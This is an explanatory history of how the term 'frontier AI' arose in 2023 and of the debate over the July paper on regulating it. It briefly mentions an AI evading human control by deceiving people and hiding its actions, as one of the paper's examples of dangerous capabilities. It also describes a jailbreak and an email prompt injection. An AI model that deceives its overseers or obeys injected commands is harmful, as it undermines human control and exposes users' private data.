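# The term "frontier AI": its coinage, its spread in 2023 and its critics

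## The policy setting of 2023 and earlier uses of "frontier AI"

"Frontier AI" refers to the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and answer questions in almost any field. Some people reserve the term for models that could be severely dangerous. It and the related term "frontier model" entered official language in 2023. By November, four companies had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, the British government had a Frontier AI Taskforce, and an international summit on the risks of frontier AI had met at Bletchley Park in England. According to the European University Institute in Florence, the officials behind that autumn's policy meetings stressed that "frontier AI" was bringing humankind to a turning point in history.

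The term has two overlapping definitions. Under the relative definition, a model is frontier if it matches the most capable models of the day. The UK government used this definition for its summit, and its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* calls it the government's "chosen" definition, which hints that there were others. Under the danger-based definition, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used that July, a model is frontier if it could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety. The two definitions can classify the same model differently as newer models appear. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post written after the Frontier Model Forum's launch for people who brief policymakers, gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-4 was then frontier under the relative definition, but would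 presumably stop being so once a much more powerful GPT-5 appeared. A future model that is powerful by the standards of 2023 could still meet the danger-based definition, even if it is unexceptional in the year of its release.

People argued over the wording because rules may come to depend on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions for 69 terms, includes six definitions of "frontier model" and explains what can go wrong when a legislature chooses a poor definition. A statutory definition determines what a law covers. Courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intended. A definition can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, then had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary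 computers overtook it. A future law could therefore cover different companies depending on whether "frontier" means newest or most dangerous.

### The models, and how people measure them

The models in question are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from a huge body of text and computer code by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Anderljung and colleagues remark on how broad the resulting abilities are for so simple a method. A developer can then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and other companies can build it into their own products. A recommender system that suggests videos is far less versatile.

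That breadth created a problem for regulators. The European Union's draft AI Act classified much of AI by use, with stricter rules for "high-risk" applications. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly low-risk setting. Anyone who accepted the objection needed a way to refer to certain models regardless of their use. The term "foundation model" already existed, but it covered small and harmless models as well as the largest. Its origin is clearer than that of "frontier AI". Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in August 2021 and explained why the existing names were inadequate. "Large language model", for example, was too narrow for a method that reached beyond language.

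Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single pieces of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, often comes up in policy discussions. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take nearly four months. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, recalled in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half months, seven times faster than Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for the growth of computer chips.

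Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's performance improves fairly predictably with more computation and data. Compute is thus a rough proxy for capability, and a convenient one because developers can estimate it before training, when the model's abilities are still unknown. Two of the six definitions that the Institute for Law & AI collected rely on compute alone. One uses a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. The other includes every model within one order of magnitude of GPT-4, given as more than 2×10^24 FLOP, which is one-fiftieth of the first figure.

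### The first half of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022, and the public began to talk about foundation models. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In mid-May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that it should consider requiring developers to get a government licence to build or release a model. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the largest laboratories and many leading researchers signed it.

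Many people who worked on AI thought extinction was the wrong subject to focus on. In *Frontier AI*, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich (2023) quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who saw no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed to systems already used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports, many of them inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. He thought looking for risks that might never exist was a distraction from these problems.

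Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also noted that very few existing tests for AI models covered harm on anything like that scale. The tests measured such things as racial and gender bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues saw this narrow coverage as a gap, but for someone like Sharkey, the subjects of those tests were the problems that still needed solving. Governments were then drafting their first rules for these models, so a term that drew their attention to one set of risks was likely to look partisan to people who worked on the other.

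### Nerlich's search for the phrase

Nerlich published a short history of the phrase on a University of Nottingham blog on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit, and was open about how she compiled it. She published it after seeing two academics disagree on social media about where the term came from.

Nerlich began with the *Oxford English Dictionary*. It had no entry for "frontier AI", but it did have one for "frontier" as an adjective: "At the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology; pioneering, innovative." The older of its two examples is from a 1955 issue of *Ordnance*, an American magazine. The writer called supporting research the lifeblood of "frontier technology" and placed guided missiles at that frontier. The other is a 2018 tweet that listed AI, blockchain, big data and biometrics among the "frontier technologies" that might help with problems of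 development and health. Nerlich noticed the missiles but judged that even there the emphasis was on innovation.

Next she searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence". The search returned hundreds of irrelevant articles about AI as the next, new or final frontier, and she skimmed the results from 2006 onwards. The phrase itself appeared around 2018, quite often in Chinese sources. On 12 March 2018 *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's minister of science and technology, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine*, a trade publication, wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

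She found only nine results for "frontier AI" in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The earliest was a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. Searching for "frontier artificial intelligence" produced three more results, the earliest of which was also a 2019 publication by Chinese researchers, on financial innovation.

Nerlich described the meanings in the Chinese news reports as quite neutral and contrasted these early uses with the sense of danger that the phrase carried by 2023. The contrast holds, although some of these texts already expressed worry. Wan spoke of research into laws on privacy, employment and national security, and the medical article called for a global ethical framework for "frontier AI applications in medicine". But these concerns were about AI in ordinary use, and nobody was suggesting that "frontier" marked out the systems that might cause a disaster.

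Wan's "frontier" describes scientific issues, and the one in *CIO Magazine* describes research, so neither names a class of models. The medical article comes closer, but the finance article counts expert systems, which had their heyday in the 1980s, among its frontier technologies. The words "frontier" and "AI" were therefore used together by 2018 at the latest, but they meant roughly "cutting-edge AI", which is less specific than what officials meant by the term at Bletchley Park.

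Her method was also limited because she searched news articles and academic publications, which are poor places to find the working vocabulary of AI companies. The companies tend to announce things in blog posts and preprints (papers put online before any journal has reviewed them). She searched for "frontier AI" but not "frontier model". Her account then jumps from 2019 to July 2023, "leaving out a lot of developments", as she puts it, and the missing years matter most for the question that prompted her search.

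### Did OpenAI coin the term?

When the British government published the agenda for the first day of its summit, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the terms. He added that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. The first proper definition that Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, "with a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood that the term had been in use earlier. Nerlich records no answer from Stilgoe.

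Stilgoe's claim is understandable. Anderljung and colleagues say in their abstract that they focus on "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which sounds as if they are coining the term. OpenAI also posted the paper on its website, where *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) is dated 6 July, the day the preprint appeared. It is unknown whether Stilgoe had either of these in mind.

The list of authors supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Four of the 24 give OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth worked on the paper while a contractor for the company. Two of the four, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, are among the six lead authors, so OpenAI's part was larger than the count alone suggests. But the other four lead authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind, the University of Virginia and a British think tank. The paper also includes a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement by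 any author's employer.

Anthropic had used the term four months before the July paper, in *Core views*, which it published on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. The company wrote there that it existed in large part because it thought safety research on "'frontier' AI systems" was necessary. The quotation marks around "frontier" are Anthropic's own, and they suggest that its staff were borrowing jargon or knew that readers might find the word odd. The section heading directly above that sentence has "frontier models" without them. Neither phrase comes with a definition.

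The frontier in this text is a position in a race, and Anthropic's case for its own existence depends on staying near it. The company held that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It added that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. If this is right, careful researchers can't confine themselves to systems "far behind the frontier", and somebody who cares about safety has to build large models. Anthropic conceded that this could speed up the technology it worried about.

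Then, on 24 May 2023, came the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Its subject is model evaluation, the testing of AI models, and in particular tests for capabilities that could contribute to harm on an extreme scale: tens of thousands of deaths, say, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The authors expected such risks to be concentrated, in the near term, at the frontier of research, and so they had to say what they meant by that. They "loosely" defined the frontier as models that meet two conditions:

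- The model is close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models.
- It differs from other models in scale, in design, or in the mix of capabilities and behaviours that results.

The first condition is there because a more capable model can do more things well, including harmful things, and the second because researchers understand a novel model less well than a familiar one. Even a very capable model would fail the second condition if it closely copied a leading model, while a model slightly worse than the best could pass both. The first condition also depends on an average that nobody had calculated, and the authors admit in a footnote that calculating it would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weigh them.

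The May definition does not mention danger. Shevlane and colleagues covered that with a separate rule of thumb that a model should count as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued harmful ends of its own. A model could therefore meet one standard without meeting the other. Six weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues included the possibility of danger in their definition of frontier AI. The difference is easy to miss, and even the Institute for Law & AI groups the May definition with a danger-based one under "unexpected capabilities", although the May definition's two conditions only compare models with one another.

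Ó hÉigeartaigh's "first proper definition" needs amending, because the May paper has an earlier one, if a loose definition counts. That paper defines only "the frontier", so the reader has to infer what a frontier model is. OpenAI's share in it was even smaller, with two of the 21 authors working there and ten at Google DeepMind.

This counts against Stilgoe's claim as he worded it, but less against his complaint about the influence of the AI industry, since OpenAI was only one company in it. Including the one author from Anthropic, 13 of the May paper's 21 authors worked for AI developers. The July paper had a much smaller industry share, with eight of 24 authors, or nine with the contractor. Four of the eight had an OpenAI affiliation, two were at Google DeepMind, one was at Microsoft and one was at Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer.

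Seven people co-wrote both papers, and the July authors thank four more of the May authors for their feedback. The word probably passed between the two groups in conversation and shared drafts, but neither paper explains where it came from.

### How the phrase became current

In May 2023, the people who would soon make "frontier" prominent still mostly used other terms. Shevlane and colleagues defined the word, but used "general-purpose models" in the heading of the section containing the definition. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), which Google DeepMind published the next day to announce the paper, also opened with a framework for evaluating "general-purpose models". Microsoft preferred "highly capable foundation model" in a policy document that month.

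This changed in July 2023. Four days after the regulation paper appeared, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarised it for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to set thresholds for "frontier models", which it still put in quotation marks. Anderljung and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the regulation paper, list CNAS among their affiliations, so the think tank is unlikely to have arrived at the term independently. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum.

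The forum post on terminology has some direct, if anecdotal, evidence of the announcement's effect. Its author observed that industry seemed to have converged on the term, and warned readers that using it might make them seem more sympathetic to industry. One of the specialists who commented on a draft reported using "frontier model" sometimes, "especially since the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum". A later revision of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Forum as adopters of the term.

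Stilgoe could more safely have written that the industry popularised the phrase, though several companies, a few research institutes and the British government, which used it for a taskforce and a summit, would share the credit. Nobody has shown who first called a large general-purpose model a frontier model. Anthropic's post of March 2023 is an early use by a laboratory, but there may well be earlier ones in the posts and preprints of 2022, which Nerlich's databases were unlikely to catch. No source establishes whether the companies took the word from the researchers or the reverse, and the question may not have a clear answer because so many people belonged to both groups.

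The main adoptions between April and November 2023, in order:

| Date (2023) | Who | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | British government | Announces £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" | Nerlich |
| 24 May | Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere | Loosely define "the frontier" by comparison with the most capable models | Shevlane and colleagues |
| 6 July | Researchers at 22 organisations | Define "frontier AI" models by the dangers they could pose | Anderljung and colleagues |
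| 20 July | Center for a New American Security | Asks for US government thresholds for "frontier models" | CNAS |
| 21 July | White House | Uses "frontier" in a document on voluntary commitments by AI companies | *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* |
| 26 July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Announce the "Frontier Model Forum" | Nerlich |
| September | British government | Announces the taskforce's new name, "Frontier AI Taskforce" | Nerlich |
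| 16 October | British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Announces a summit agenda on "the risks of Frontier AI" | Nerlich |
| October | British government | Defines "frontier AI" for the summit by comparison with the most advanced models | UK government |
| 1–2 November | British government | Hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Nerlich |

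## The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation"

The danger-based definition of frontier AI dates from 6 July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues posted *Frontier AI Regulation* online. They wanted governments to regulate a kind of model that, as far as they could tell, nobody had yet released, so they defined it by the dangerous things it might be able to do.

Eight of the 24 authors came from AI developers, four of them from OpenAI. The list also includes four people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, academics from six universities, staff of several think tanks and two people from the law firm Akin Gump. Some belong to more than one group: Gillian Hadfield, for example, listed the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI as her affiliations. Authorship meant having contributed ideas or work, which could include taking part in a workshop on a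 draft, and neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. In their summary for the Centre, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies' interests and called this suspicion "healthy".

### What the definition covers

A frontier AI model, in the paper, is a foundation model that is highly capable and "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The harm might be physical, or it might be the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, and it could come from misuse or from an accident. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough:

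- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with very little instruction from the user
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control by deceiving people and hiding what it is doing

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that it was unclear where to draw the line. It said that the models in use in July 2023 did "not yet appear to possess" such capabilities, which testers had looked for in some cases, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might have them.

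The definition covers only foundation models, so it leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Somebody who builds a model to find the most toxic compounds or the most virulent pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it. The authors thought that existing law should already cover such a person, and that legislators should urgently fix it where it didn't. The developer of a foundation model, by contrast, may not know what the model can do.

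This exclusion fits awkwardly with some of the paper's evidence. To show that models were starting to help with weapons, "Frontier AI Regulation" cited an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules. The system produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but it was too narrow to count as frontier AI. The paper's other example is closer to the definition: a group had connected a large language model to the internet and an automated laboratory, and reported that in some cases the system would work out how to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The paper also specified that a foundation model would count as frontier AI if somebody could fine-tune it to be dangerous in a single narrow field.

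The authors chose "could" over "do" in their definition because many of the precautions they had in mind, such as a risk assessment before training, come before anyone knows what the model can do. But if nobody can predict a model's capabilities, almost any large new model could be dangerous. To narrow the field, they suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art and, as a first approximation, at those trained with a very large amount of compute. In practice, then, the danger-based definition depended on the relative one, because a regulator would have to find potentially dangerous models by comparing them with others.

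"Frontier AI Regulation" avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the draft EU AI Act and other legislation that already used it. The paper described frontier AI as a narrower class of general-purpose AI, with capabilities that are "relatively advanced and novel". A model can only be novel relative to earlier models, and the paper's formal definition doesn't mention novelty.

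Two of the lead authors, Anderljung and Korinek, later added the comparison to the definition. In January 2024 they wrote in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that the July paper had "introduced the term" for highly capable models that are at the frontier in their capabilities and could also be dangerous. Of these last two conditions, the original definition includes only the danger. "Introduced" is also too strong, because Anthropic had written about frontier models in March 2023, but the paper did give the term its danger-based meaning.

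### Why regulate before a model is in use?

Like Shevlane and colleagues, Anderljung and colleagues thought that rules based on how people use a system, though valuable, would miss some of the most severe risks. The July paper gives three reasons, each corresponding to part of its definition.

One problem that "Frontier AI Regulation" describes is the "unexpected capabilities problem". Scaling laws predict a model's overall performance, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers called these jumps a "mirage" of the scoring. If a test gives credit only for exactly the right answer, a model that is getting steadily closer will score nothing until it gets there. The paper replies that people often care about exactness, in mathematics for example, and that although a gradual measure might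 predict the jump, nobody knows in advance which measure to use.

Users can also discover capabilities after release, when they fine-tune a model, connect it to tools or find better ways to phrase a request. For example, asking a model to think step by step can improve its answers. According to Anderljung and Korinek, nobody discovered how well this worked until nine months after GPT-3 became widely available to researchers. If so, even conscientious testing before release can miss important capabilities.

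The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably prevent harm from a model that is in use. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. In April 2023, ChatGPT gave instructions for making napalm after a user asked it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide commands in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the owner's private data. Developers also can't tell some harmful uses from good ones, because a propagandist and a company that wants persuasive copy may ask for much the same thing.

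The last is the "proliferation problem", the spread of capabilities to people no regulator can reach. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. That February, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although the paper notes that models made this way seem less capable than the original. Thieves might also take a model before its release, and a rule about releasing it would then come too late.

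The authors proposed three kinds of government action in response to these problems. Governments should help set safety standards, along with companies, academics and consumer representatives. They should learn what developers are doing through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They should also be able to enforce the standards. The suggested standards include risk assessments, testing by outside experts, and repeated checks after release, perhaps every three months. The assessment would determine how a developer could release a model. If it found severe risks to be very unlikely, frontier rules would add no restrictions. If it found severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce, the developer should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

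"Frontier AI Regulation" considered licensing as its strictest form of enforcement. A licence for release would resemble the approval of a new drug. Licences for development are rarer, but American law already has something similar for experimental aircraft and for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. The paper saw a case for requiring both, because a company may use a model internally, or let paid testers try it, long before releasing it to the public.

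"Frontier AI Regulation" called licensing warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Applying it to the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether a licensing regime would be "warranted and feasible right now". Yet the paper concludes that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", a sentence critics quickly picked up.

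### Turning the definition into law

Anderljung and colleagues called their own definition "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and tried to improve on it in an appendix. Because rules might apply to development, they wanted a test that a developer could apply to a planned model before training it. Such a test could not depend on how the finished model performs, so it would have to use inputs such as the data, the algorithms and the compute.

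The simplest option was a fixed compute threshold. "Frontier AI Regulation" gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and cited estimates suggesting that no model to date had used that much. Such a threshold is objective and can be applied before training, as the paper wanted. It also picks out companies that can afford to comply, since the paper estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more.

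The drawback of a compute threshold is that algorithms improve. The same 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so a model below the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. The authors suggested that the threshold could fall according to a formula, much as some sums of money in American law rise with inflation. They also saw a loophole, since a developer could stay under the threshold and publish the model, and somebody else could then train it further until the total was above the threshold. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

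The appendix uses the figure of 10^26 in two ways. It counts every foundation model above the figure as potentially dangerous, and it exempts models below it, to reassure academics and small companies that the rules don't concern them. The exemption is the more modest proposal because it leaves open which of the larger models a regulator should cover.

Another option was to regulate only models expected to outperform the most capable model that testers had shown to be safe. This threshold would rise as more models passed the tests, and regulators would have fewer models to deal with. But someone would have to predict, before training, whether a new model would be better than an old one. A developer might use less compute than a rival and still produce a more capable model with a new algorithm or better data.

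"Frontier AI Regulation" does not settle how dangerous a capability must be to count. It considers letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but raises the concern that the list would keep growing. It also considers having the legislature name factors for the regulator to weigh, such as the scale and probability of harm, but expects the resulting estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, published in November 2023 by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says that putting a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into practice is not self-evident or value-neutral, and in some cases may not even be technically feasible.

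The authors disagreed about how to define frontier AI. In a section on uncertainties, they noted that the danger-based definition requires a judgement of how likely a model is to be dangerous before the rules can be applied to it. Some preferred to define the frontier as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by using more compute than any model already in use. This is a form of the relative definition, and a regulator could apply it without assessing danger. The paper doesn't identify the authors who held this view.

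Tim Fist, one of the paper's 24 authors, later wrote *Regulating the AI Frontier* with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reported on workshops that their two think tanks held in the summer of 2023. Fist and Toner pointed out that a danger-based definition doesn't match the ordinary sense of "frontier", because in time it would cover models far behind the best. They thought the relative definition was a more feasible basis for regulation. They also distinguished a "thin" frontier of unprecedented models from a "thicker" one that includes models somewhat behind. Both think tanks had industry ties in this work: Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft were technical contributors.

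Toner and Fist defined a frontier model simply as one that goes beyond what anybody has seen, and they proposed a different policy to match. The natural first step under their definition is to find out more about such models, so they suggested a register in which developers would report compute, test results and safety practices. They considered training licences, among other requirements, difficult to implement at the time because best practice was immature and agencies lacked expertise. They also doubted that a compute threshold alone would work in the long run. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer facing strict rules above a compute threshold would have a similar reason to count its compute in ways that keep it below the limit.

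### The dispute over licensing

People were already arguing about licensing when the paper appeared. In May, Altman had asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, echoed him shortly afterwards. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* argued that licensing would do too little, especially if it applied only above such a scale. Most of the critics discussed here feared instead that it would do a great deal, mainly for the benefit of large companies.

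The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on 10 June, nearly four weeks before "Frontier AI Regulation". They argued that malicious developers would ignore licensing rules, and that governments could catch them only by monitoring data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over 60 days.

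Falcon is a weak example against the July proposal. Even if each chip had performed 10^15 operations a second, more than that type of chip can, the training run would have used about 2×10^24 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the suggested threshold. The trend in algorithmic efficiency is a better argument. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models as fast as they had for image classifiers, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need only about 2.3×10^24 seven years later. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would work for "a few years" at most. Supporters of licensing could accept that and still want those years, if society used them to prepare.

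They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of apps depend on the same model, a security flaw in it affects all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software may find that every company uses the same software. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence their users' opinions. The two arguments are in some tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't keep many competitors out, but both can hold if law-abiding newcomers obey the rule and determined criminals don't.

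Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, responded to the paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on 10 July 2023. He had seen the paper before its release, and his essay began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses. Anderljung and Jade Leung had agreed to the review, and Yonadav Shavit, another of the paper's authors, helped Howard strengthen the critique.

Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will do no harm with it. He argued that a regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, as OpenAI does by offering a chat window but not the weights of GPT-4. People inside the company would still have the full model and could modify it, study it and use it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, this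 would give them an enormous advantage, and everyone who craves power would try to get the same access by stealing a copy, taking a job at the company or spending the $100 million or so that Howard thought a model like GPT-4 might cost. If AI did not become that powerful, the rules would have been unnecessary.

Much of this depends on reading the proposal as a demand for guaranteed safety. The paper does refer to "ensuring" that frontier models serve the public interest, and Howard emphasized that word. But its proposed standards are based on a judgement of risk, and would allow unrestricted release of a model that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Howard was right, though, that the authors would keep some frontier models closed. They called open release potentially "an important public good", but wanted models with dangerous capabilities kept closed until developers could show that releasing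 them was safe.

Both sides drew on computer security. Howard cited the field's distrust of secrecy as protection, and expected that many independent experts with full access would find and fix more dangers than a few employees could. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that security researchers keep a newly found flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to repair it. The two sides disagreed about whether wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers. Anderljung and colleagues listed this question among their uncertainties, and Howard supported his answer mainly with the history of open-source software and the observation that most people are not "Bad Guys".

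He also thought the rules could not be enforced, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a large model over the internet. Stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit himself had called "highly unacceptable" in an earlier paper. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could create frontier models, regulators might do better to focus on how people use them and on protection against dangerous uses, but they expected the most capable models to keep needing vast amounts of compute. In 2023 such models depended on tightly connected chips in a few companies' data centres, but Toner and Fist warned that heavy regulation might give developers a reason to find another way to train them.

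Howard wanted to regulate uses of AI, by holding liable whoever causes harm and requiring disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argued that a model is a mathematical function and can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This is correct, but it doesn't address theft or leaks, since a criminal who has the weights won't disclose anything. Anderljung and Korinek later proposed regulating both models and their uses, as in aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and other rules cover who may fly it and how the airline maintains it.

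Anderljung and colleagues conceded that a licensing regime "could have the effect of centralizing power" with the licensed companies. They also worried that a government might abuse its power over AI development. They wanted governments to act against abuses of market dominance, help smaller developers with the cost of compliance and support wide access to low-risk systems. These measures address competition better than they address Howard's main fear, because outsiders with access to a low-risk system still could not do what insiders can do with the full model. Howard acknowledged that he had never seen anyone else raise this problem, let alone solve it.

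The critics' other charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Howard thought a licensing board would be an obvious target because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. The paper's authors agreed that the risk was real, because regulators need expertise and much of it is inside the companies. They suggested drawing on independent experts, rotating roles within agencies and making officials wait before they move between the regulator and industry. These safeguards would apply only once a regulator existed, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that "the ongoing lobbying for a licensing regime" was already a form of capture. OpenAI and Microsoft were both calling for licences, and both had staff among the paper's authors.

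Some critics thought the subject was a distraction. Howard quoted Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, who called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating extinction. Gomez also ran Cohere, whose research arm employed one of the paper's authors. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that regulators should urgently address the harms of existing systems, and that frontier rules should be only part of a wider policy. Toner and Fist said much the same, and named discrimination by algorithms, disinformation and job losses as harms that don't mainly come from the most advanced systems. Disinformation is also one of the July paper's four examples of what a frontier model might do, so present and future harms were not as separate as either side sometimes suggested. But Anderljung and colleagues didn't say how governments should divide their limited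 time between them, which was what worried the critics.

The US government began with reporting requirements. Under President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the models from theft and what testers had found. The order's term for these models, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* records, was "dual-use foundation model", not "frontier" model. The order did not require licences, and Anderljung and Korinek objected that a government that learned of a dangerous model might have no clear power to stop its release. They still wanted a licensing regime, but by then they also accepted that stricter rules might leave the market for the most advanced models more concentrated. To counter this, they proposed using antitrust law and giving smaller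 developers access to public computing resources.

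## The Frontier Model Forum and the companies' use of the term

Within three weeks of the July paper, the largest AI companies had endorsed two documents that defined frontier models by comparison with existing models, without mentioning danger. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, and four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July. This kind of definition suited the commitments, which covered future models, better than the Forum, which used it to decide which companies could join.

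### The White House commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, which the companies meant to keep until regulation covered much the same issues. For example, they promised to let insiders and outside experts test their models for dangers, to protect model weights from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.

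A clause above the list limits any promise about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This means more powerful than any model released by then, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Five of the eight commitments mention particular models: those on testing, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content and publishing reports on each model. In these areas the companies promised nothing about models already in use. OpenAI's promise to protect unreleased weights, for instance, didn't cover GPT-4's. The other three commitments, on sharing information, studying risks to society and building AI for "society's greatest challenges", have no such limit.

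CNAS (2023), the think tank that had asked for thresholds for "frontier models" the day before the announcement, welcomed the focus on this class of models. But it pointed out that the commitments would not cover a new model no better than GPT-4, and seemed not to cover narrower systems either. Some narrower systems were apparently in scope, though, because one of the commitments' benchmarks was DALL-E 2, which only made images. A better image generator would apparently have been covered even if it could do little else. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described the commitments as targeting frontier models, which they took to be general-purpose, but the clause itself uses the looser word "generative" and covers only models beyond the frontier.

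The meaning of "current" is unclear. If it referred to July 2023, every later model stronger than GPT-4 would be covered. If it referred to the day of each release, a company could release the world's second-best model every year without ever having to test it or report on it. The named models suggest a fixed baseline, but the clause lists them only as examples.

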